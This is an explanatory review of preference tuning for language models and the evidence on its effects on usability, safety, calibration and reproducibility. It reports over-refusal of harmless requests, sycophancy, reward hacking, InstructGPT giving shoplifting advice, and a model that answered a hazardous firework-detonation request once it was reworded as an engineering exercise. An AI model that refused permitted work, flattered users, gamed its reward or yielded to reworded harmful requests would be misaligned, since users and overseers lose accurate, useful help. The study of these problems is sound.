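# How tuning language models to human preferences affects their usability, safety and reproducibility

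## The claim and the training process behind it

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. To build a chat assistant, a developer first trains a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a vast collection of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant, because its training does not distinguish between answering a question and continuing the web page that contains it. The developer then turns the base model into a product through several further kinds of training, called post-training, which include preference tuning. OpenAI published the best-known version of preference tuning in March 2022, some months before it launched ChatGPT, and other companies with chat products soon adopted similar methods.

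In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that outsiders could download. The accompanying paper, *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), explains why earlier downloadable base models were no substitute for ChatGPT, Bard or Claude. The companies behind those products had tuned them heavily toward human preferences, which "greatly enhances their usability and safety". *LLAMA 2* adds that this step can require a lot of computing and human annotation and "is often not transparent or easily reproducible", which slows alignment research outside the companies. The paper makes these claims in its introduction, as motivation, and cites no source for them. It later reports human ratings of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's tuned model, but the claims in the introduction are about other companies' products.

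The remark bundles several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

People shown a base model's answer beside a finished product's will nearly always pick the product, which tells us little about how preference tuning affects usability. Better evidence would come from comparing the tuned model with the same model just before preference tuning, using prompts written by real users and judges who had no part in the training data. Usability also depends on consistency, which Touvron and colleagues did not mention. An assistant is less usable if it gives a different answer when the user rewords the question. Researchers can test this by asking the same question repeatedly and in several wordings, then checking whether the answers agree and stay equally good.

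A safety evaluation should measure both how often a model gives harmful answers to hostile prompts and how often it refuses harmless requests. The first measure is nearly worthless alone, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The evaluation should also measure faults that tuning might add, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment.

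The complaints about the process require other kinds of evidence. Cost depends on how much developers spent on annotation and computing, and on whether anyone can reuse what they paid for. Transparency can be audited by checking whether developers publish the data, the instructions to annotators, the reward models and the code. Reproducibility depends on how close outsiders get when they try to repeat the work, though "reproducible" has at least three meanings here, which people often confuse.

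### From base model to chat model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares a base model, where the training process starts, with a tuned one. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. The tuned model Tülu 3 405B named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

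The standard method for training a language model to follow instructions comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. The training set covered about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors, who also wrote the answers. Some developers stopped at this stage. But good example answers are expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.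 The training signal also differs, since SFT pushes the model toward one specific text, token by token, while a comparison concerns whole answers and includes an example of what to avoid.

OpenAI next collected comparisons. Its models wrote four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on these pairs. A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number predicting how much people would like the answer.

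The last step was reinforcement learning. The SFT model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels this time. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the SFT model in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Llama 2-Chat followed the same plan but repeated the cycle more times. Meta's annotators compared answers every week, always including output from recent versions of the model, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on kinds of text missing from its training data. Comparisons of answers from the current or a recent version of the model are called on-policy data. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used the safety score whenever a prompt looked risky or that score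 fell below a threshold. It produced five successive RLHF versions, most of them using only rejection sampling and no PPO. In rejection sampling, the model generates many answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the model is then trained on the highest-scoring answers with ordinary fine-tuning.

Some of this was trial and error. The third version got worse at rhyming, and the researchers fixed it by bringing back the best answers from earlier rounds.

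### The formulas

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If two answers to the same prompt have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

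$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1. The gap is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the annotator preferred the second, the loss is 1.31. Widening the gap to 3 would cut the first loss to 0.05 but raise the second to 3.05. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons, so if annotators split 73 to 27 on a pair like this, the scores settle about 1 apart.

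The prediction depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. This is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A high score therefore means that an answer is better than the alternatives people saw, but it may still be bad. In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe, and the annotator still had to choose one. The basic formula also assigns each answer one score for everybody. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of comparisons, and the formula cannot represent the possibility that they wanted different things.

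In the reinforcement learning stage, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, normally the SFT model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute the divergence, we sample many answers from the tuned model, divide the tuned model's probability of writing each answer by the starting model's, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the tuned model regularly writes things that the starting model would almost never have written.

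The penalty for drifting from the original model is needed because the reward model is only an approximation. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, in which answers score high with the reward model but low with people. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that without the penalty, a model may lose variety and converge on a single high-scoring answer.

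The number $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure. This way of writing the objective follows Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who also give its exact solution in the ideal case:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

In words, the tuned model takes the starting model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes each of the same two answers, with scores 2 and 1, half the time. With $\beta=1$, the tuned model writes the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, which is also how often people prefer it. With $\beta=3$, it writes that answer 95% of the time, even though people's preferences and the reward model haven't changed. Much of what goes wrong with preference tuning resembles this exaggeration of people's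 preferences on a larger scale.

A warning for anyone who goes on to read the papers: many of them put $\beta$ on the KL term itself, as reward minus $\beta$ times KL. In those papers a larger $\beta$ means *less* pressure. Ouyang and colleagues write it that way, and so do Rafailov and colleagues and the Llama 2 team, while Liu and colleagues use the letter $\tau$ for the same quantity. Meta set its $\beta$ to 0.01 for the smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for the larger ones. In the notation used here those are 100 and 200. (They can't be set beside the toy example, since Meta rescaled its rewards first.)

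Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues is short. Solve the equation above for the reward, and it comes out as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so that awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from the model's own probabilities:

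$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, then with $\beta=1$ the implied chance of preference is 80% and the loss is 0.22. This is far simpler to run than PPO, and it made preference tuning practical for groups without much engineering behind them. The price is that the comparisons usually come from a fixed dataset, so the model gets no feedback on the answers it has started to write during training. Meta had gone to some trouble to collect exactly that kind of feedback.

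### How the recipe changed between 2022 and 2026

Many of these components now play only a minor part in the process. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, judge that recipes changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. The table is based on their account.

| Date | Model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning |
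| July 2023 | Llama 2-Chat (Meta) | SFT, then repeated rounds of RLHF with two reward models |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | Six rounds of filtering by a reward model, SFT and DPO |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Short SFT, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, SFT on selected outputs, more reinforcement learning |
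| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialist models, merged by distillation |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | Three specialist reinforcement learning runs, SFT on their outputs, a final run |

Preference tuning no longer has to involve human preferences, at least not directly. A language model can compare answers in place of a person, following written instructions, and this AI feedback is much cheaper to collect. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation between two researchers who had worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, Nathan Lambert guessed that some human preference data remains in use but that synthetic data now has a much bigger role. For the institute's Olmo 3, developers had a larger and a smaller model of the same family answer each prompt and treated the larger model's answer as the preferred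 one, without a judge comparing the two.

Verifiable rewards were a bigger departure from human preferences. For a math problem with a known answer, or a program that must pass a set of tests, an automatic check can replace the reward model. DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning on such checks the central part of its training. These checks don't depend on annotators' approval, but they also don't measure whether an answer is polite, clear or wise to give, so they replace preferences only for some tasks.

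The newest change is to train many specialists and merge them. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in *MOPD*, a paper from Xiaomi and Peking University. They first give the base model a general round of SFT. From that checkpoint they train separate specialists, each with a reward that suits its field, such as known answers for math or executable test environments for software. Then they go back to the SFT checkpoint and train it as a student. The student writes an answer to, say, a math problem. At every token of that answer, the math specialist supplies the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the specialist's.

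Ma and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with specialists in math, instruction following and software engineering. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the level of the SFT checkpoint and 1 is the level of the specialists. Distillation reached 0.94, mixing all the rewards in a single run reached 0.88, training on one field after another reached 0.78, and averaging the specialists' parameters reached 0.33. Distillation's lead over the mixed run is modest, but part of its appeal is that separate teams can build specialists in parallel without breaking each other's work.

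Other developers have adopted this approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for areas such as math, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, each trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning before they were merged. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as further adopters. Lambert and Timbers, however, describe GLM-5 as a sequence of reinforcement learning stages, so even close readers of the technical reports classify these pipelines differently. All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods.

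*Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists into one student without verifier rewards or the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The only training signal in that stage is how likely the relevant specialist was to write each token. Human preferences can therefore reach the student only indirectly, through the SFT data or through a specialist whose own training included a preference reward.

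Preferences still matter. In the Interconnects conversation, Finbarr Timbers noted that DPO has disappeared from most leading recipes, but he suspected that some of these changes follow fashion more than careful experiments. His example was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers kept a traditional RLHF stage and reported large gains from it.

### What "tuned against untuned" compares

The simplest test of the 2023 claim, comparing a base model with a finished chat model, is therefore hard to interpret because it measures the effect of all of post-training at once. Lambert's two answers about the president in 2006 differ enormously, but the tuned model had been through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and SFT alone teaches a model to answer and then stop. Preference tuning may account for most of the difference or very little of it. By 2026, post-training also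 includes reasoning training and perhaps a dozen specialists.

Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by testing the SFT checkpoint against the same model after preference tuning, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they scored GPT-3, the SFT model and the RLHF model separately. They can also run a pipeline twice, with and without the preference stage, or vary only $\beta$. These designs need intermediate checkpoints or the means to retrain, and outsiders studying a commercial product generally have neither.

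Even the cleaner designs don't completely separate SFT from preference tuning. Rejection sampling in Llama 2 fine-tuned the model on example answers, as SFT does, but a reward model trained on human preferences had picked those answers. Meta applied this sampling only to the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on the answers it selected. Lambert said in the same conversation that the SFT data for Olmo 3 came largely from the outputs of Qwen and DeepSeek models. Those models had already been through their own post-training, so an "SFT-only" checkpoint trained on their answers may have picked up some effects of preference tuning without a preference stage. Comparing that checkpoint with the finished model would then understate what preferences contributed. Comparing the base model with the finished product overstates it, probably by much more.

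### Three meanings of "reproducible"

In the strictest sense, reproducing a model means rerunning its training with the same data, code and settings and getting the same model, or very nearly the same. For RLHF, this requires the prompts, the comparisons, the reward model and the order of the steps, including any weekly batches. Exact repetition is difficult even for the developer, because ordinary parallel computation can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. DeepSeek wrote special low-level routines for V4 to get bit-for-bit identical results across training and inference. Outsiders can attempt a rerun only with a fully open model, one released with its data, training code and intermediate checkpoints as well as its weights.

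In a looser sense, reproducing a model means reaching similar behavior with different data and perhaps a different algorithm. Touvron and colleagues had something closer to this in mind, since they hoped their detailed description would let others reproduce tuned models and keep improving their safety. But a description may not be enough. Lambert, who has built several such pipelines, said that even a fully documented recipe is hard to modify and study, and that a recipe which runs stably for its developers is hard to rebuild from scratch. NVIDIA had a related problem within the company while building Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its researchers found that specialist models from substantially different training pipelines did not merge well into one student, and they attributed this to having developed the teachers and student in parallel.

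Reproducing a result on a hosted model, which a company runs on its own servers and others reach over the internet, means repeating a measurement rather than rebuilding the model. Whether a second researcher can do this depends on whether the company still serves the same model and how much its answers vary from one request to the next. The Llama 2 paper's human evaluation relied on this kind of access when it compared Llama 2-Chat with OpenAI's ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) and Google's PaLM (chat-bison-001). Anyone can still download Llama 2-Chat, but OpenAI and Google have since retired those two versions, so outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison.

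## Developers' own comparisons before and after tuning

Several developers have used their intermediate checkpoints to compare the same model at different stages of training. The best-known comparisons date from 2022 and 2023 and are the most likely basis for the remark in the Llama 2 paper.

### What raters preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and asked contractors to compare several models' answers. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

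However, a bare instruction is a poor way to use a base model. Experienced GPT-3 users put a few worked examples before their request, so the researchers also tested it that way. Two of them spent an hour each looking for good examples, and they kept the set with the highest reward model score. InstructGPT won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with these examples, so a well-chosen prompt had closed part of the gap without any training.

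Both figures measure all of post-training. InstructGPT's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model comes closer to isolating preference tuning. It was about 73%, where 50% would mean no effect, which is a large effect for one stage. The comparison is imperfect because the SFT model had made 16 passes through the example answers, while the reinforcement learning run began from a checkpoint with two passes and some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

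Anthropic's early assistant offers another fairly clean comparison, because its developers skipped SFT on human-written answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started from a 52-billion-parameter model that they had trained to behave as if its prompt always contained sample dialogues with a good assistant, a step they considered much more like prompting than fine-tuning. After that, they used only reward modeling and reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers who chatted with two models at once and picked the better answer at each turn clearly favored the later checkpoints. They also preferred the finished model to professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to real tasks.

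Meta's human evaluation compared Llama 2-Chat only with other tuned models, so it doesn't show how much of the model's performance came from tuning. Touvron and colleagues collected answers to more than 4,000 prompts, some of them whole conversations, and three raters judged each pair of answers. On these everyday requests, the 70-billion-parameter model was about level with ChatGPT, a leading product at the time, winning on 36% of prompts, tying on 31.5% and losing on 32.5%. The raters often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 depending on the models compared, with close contests like this one at the low end. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, and raters judged only the last answer in each conversation.

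### Truthfulness and toxicity

Automatic tests are a useful check on these results because they don't depend on anyone's approval. Ouyang and colleagues ran them at every stage, and the table gives some of the scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. The last column shows InstructGPT, for which OpenAI mixed further training on ordinary text into the reinforcement learning. The prompts for the three language tasks at the bottom included worked examples.

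| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF plus ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Toxicity, no instruction (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
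| DROP, reasoning over a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but hardly any of the additional true answers were informative. Most of the gain in answers that were both true and informative came with reinforcement learning. This is some of the best evidence from any developer that preference tuning itself improves more than style.

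The gain depended a good deal on the prompt. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, InstructGPT's share of true and informative answers fell from 69% to 32%, compared with 24% for GPT-3.

Other developers also found improvements on TruthfulQA. Bai and colleagues report that RLHF helped their larger models, and that the benefit grew with size. Llama 2 70B rose from 50% to 64% over the whole of post-training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. The GPT-4 result deserves some caution because OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions.

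Contractors also looked for invented facts in tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text. They found some in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model 5,000 sentence openings to complete and scored the completions with an automatic classifier. Without further instructions, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful, and much more toxic when both were told to be offensive. It also did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

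Tuning GPT-3 into InstructGPT made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones. OpenAI had told the contractors who ranked answers for training to put helpfulness to the user first. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, whereas InstructGPT gave advice on how to do it.

Comparing Llama 2-Chat with InstructGPT suggests that preference tuning makes a model safer if annotators are told to prefer safe answers. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful language about social groups, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model gave toxic output 24.6% of the time and the chat model 0.01%. Preference tuning wasn't the only cause of this drop, because besides using a safety reward model, Meta had included safe example answers in supervised fine-tuning and had trained the model on answers it wrote when prompted to be responsible.

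### Losses on standard tasks

The bottom rows of the table show what researchers call an alignment tax, a loss of ability in exchange for better behavior. Reinforcement learning alone left the model about 18 points below GPT-3 on reading comprehension and 13 points below on translation. The SFT model had lost much less.

To recover the scores lost in tuning, OpenAI alternated reinforcement learning with further training on the kind of text GPT-3 had learned from. This restored reading comprehension and most of the translation score. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well. When Ouyang and colleagues raised it to 100 times its usual value in tests on the smallest model, the losses remained and the reward dropped. Even with the further training, InstructGPT still scored only 15.2 on DROP without worked examples in the prompt, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.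 Most of that loss had already appeared in the SFT model, which scored 15.8.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the smaller models' scores on a set of standard tests, but the two largest models improved when the prompt had no worked examples and held steady when it did. One possible reason is that nearly all the human comparisons were of answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the smaller models were learning from judgments about text unlike their own. Size can't be the full explanation, since InstructGPT was even larger and its scores fell. The tests also differed, in that Anthropic's were mostly multiple choice, while OpenAI's biggest losses came on tasks where the model had to write out an answer.

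On the multiple-choice parts of professional and academic exams, the base GPT-4 model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. If so, raters like a tuned model mostly because it makes abilities the base model already had easier to use. That is a gain in usability, but a narrower one than an 85% win rate might suggest.

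### Calibration

Post-training did make GPT-4 less well calibrated on those same multiple-choice formats. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to options A to D with how often it was right. It reported that the base model was highly calibrated and that post-training hurt calibration "significantly".

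This would be expected if tuning exaggerates preferences, as in the earlier worked example, where a 73% preference became a 95% probability. But OpenAI tested the model only before and after all of post-training, and outside evidence points to an earlier stage than preference tuning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports experiments in which researchers first trained models on example instructions and answers, then applied RLHF. The first step harmed calibration, and three rounds of RLHF added no significant harm. Those experiments may not carry over to GPT-4, but they make it unsafe to attribute GPT-4's loss of calibration to preference tuning.

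Some information about confidence remains after tuning. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence levels GPT-4 gives when prompted for them are substantially better calibrated than its internal probabilities. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was also far better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

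Training on verifiable rewards, which replaces human preferences with automatic checks, also makes models overconfident, according to earlier experiments cited in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A check that returns only right or wrong gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model's confidence was 51% or 99%.

### Helpful, harmless and over-cautious

Anthropic's study, by Bai and colleagues, was the first to measure how far the two goals in the 2023 claim conflict. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and picked the better answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful answer, which Anthropic then treated as the one to avoid. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so one trained mainly on helpfulness data tended to favor the more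 harmful answer.

Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data mostly resolved the conflict between the two goals, and large reward models performed better on the mix than small ones. Crowdworkers could provoke harmful responses far more easily from the model trained on helpfulness alone, while the model trained on both was still very helpful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, started with a model trained only for helpfulness and used AI feedback to train it to be harmless.

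Many versions from earlier in the project gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. This was an early case of over-refusal, or declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Bai and colleagues traced it to their data. A model can get a very good harmlessness score by learning to recognize risky prompts and reply that it can't answer, which is much easier than learning to be useful. Their comparisons also taught the model what to avoid in a hostile conversation without showing it what a really good reply would look like. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

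An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 refused too many harmless requests, such as one asking where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI attributed this partly to incomplete instructions for the people who compared answers. It added a reward from GPT-4 itself, which graded each answer against a written rubric that favored refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The finished model responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as medical questions, 29% more often. These figures compare two products built on different base models, so they don't isolate the effect of the rubric.

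Meta's safety test included more competing models. Raters used a scale from 1 to 5 to score answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts, including 623 multi-turn conversations. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of its three raters gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than those of the other models, including ChatGPT. It did relatively worse on unqualified advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer. Touvron and colleagues warn that their content standards "are likely to be biased towards" their own model. This is a serious limitation because Meta wrote the rules, trained the model on comparisons made under them, and then had raters apply them to competitors trained under other rules.

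The same test showed why violation rates can mislead. Falcon, an open-weight model from another developer, rarely broke the rules in single exchanges, largely because its answers were only a sentence or two long. Raters gave many of them a 3, the score for a safe answer that doesn't help.

Meta also measured how often the model refused harmless requests. The researchers trained six versions on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples but varied the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. Adding safety data greatly improved safety scores and left average helpfulness unchanged, according to Meta's own reward models. False refusals became more common, but even with all the safety data they made up only about 0.05% of answers to ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas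 Crack", a kind of candy.

### From refusals to safe completions

Bai and colleagues had hoped for a model that, rather than just refusing a harmful request, would explain why it was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They called this model a "hostage negotiator". OpenAI later built a version of the idea into GPT-5.

OpenAI had trained models such as o3 to judge from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows a flaw in this older method, using a request for the electrical details needed to set off a firework compound from a distance. The model supplied the numbers when the researchers worded the request like an engineering exercise, but refused when they began it with "Tell me how to", although both versions asked for the same information.

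The new method rewards the answer according to what it contains. One score, $s$, runs from 0 for a severe breach of policy to 1 for full compliance. Another, $h$, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures helpfulness, including indirect help such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The reward is a helpfulness score $h$ multiplied by a safety score $s$, so a detailed but dangerous answer with $h=1$ and $s=0$ earns nothing. A bare refusal might have $h=0.1$ and $s=1$ and earn 0.1, while a refusal with useful alternatives might have $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ and earn 0.6. The reward therefore favors answers that give as much help as the policy allows.

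OpenAI ran a controlled experiment on two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It also compared two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The test set was about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects, and another AI model graded four answers to each. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intention is unclear, and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Answers to malicious prompts about illegal activity became slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues believe the extra failures were mild.

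GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, a larger difference than in the controlled experiment. Since that experiment showed no clear gain on malicious prompts, the new safety training alone probably doesn't explain the 10 points. GPT-5 is also more capable and was trained on different data. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the method better, which is possible, but the experiment didn't test it.

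Unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

Yuan and colleagues measured over-refusal with a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4 and did not publish a refusal rate. On this scale, a bare refusal gets 1, general safety advice gets 2 and a concrete alternative gets 3, so a model can raise its score by refusing less often or by offering more help when it refuses. In the controlled experiment, the score rose by more than a point on malicious prompts, where the gain must come largely from more helpful refusals, and only slightly on benign prompts, where over-refusal would show up. The scores are averaged over only the answers graded safe, so the two models' averages cover somewhat different sets of prompts.

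Human reviewers gave a more independent view, since they judged the answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The results for GPT-5 and o3 were similar. This supports OpenAI's main conclusion that the new method makes models more helpful without making them less safe. But both models in each comparison had been through extensive safety tuning, so the study compares the two rewards with each other but not with a model trained with neither.

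*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift in post-training toward explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse but adjusts the model's internal activity to make the refusal more constructive.

### How far to trust the results

Meta released both the base and chat versions of Llama 2, so outsiders can compare them directly. When a developer doesn't release the base model, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, we depend mostly on the developer's own figures. Experiments on smaller models are not a reliable substitute. Bai and colleagues point out that someone who studied only their small models could have wrongly concluded that RLHF damages ability.

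The main weakness of these comparisons is that developers train a model to win people's approval and then use approval to measure the result. To test how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. The researchers also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the original contractors. These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training set. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than the individual preferences of 40 people. However, the second group came from the same vendors, and neither group had written the prompts or needed the answers.

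Raters can also share blind spots. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers containing broken web links, which they could have checked by clicking. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. The reward models trained on their choices had the same weakness, and one scored a polished but inaccurate account of American elections far above an honest admission of ignorance. If tuning makes answers more convincing and raters don't check them, the win rate goes up even if the answers are no better. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

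Anthropic measured how a reward model can overstate the progress of a language model tuned against it. The researchers split their preference comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They tuned a language model against the first reward model and scored it with the second. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave increasingly higher scores than the second. Crowdworkers also liked the later language models less than the reward model had predicted.

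Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. It was largest according to Meta's reward models and smaller according to GPT-4, which still gave Llama 2-Chat a win rate above 60%. Human raters preferred it in about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect this order if a model scores best with the reward models used to train it.

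Developers also choose the baseline for their comparisons. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 was 85%, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a decent prompt. To their credit, Ouyang and colleagues published both figures and acknowledged that prompts written for InstructGPT put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results. A year later, OpenAI was less forthcoming, using GPT-3.5 as the baseline for most of GPT-4's safety figures even though it had the GPT-4 base model and used it for the exam and calibration tests.

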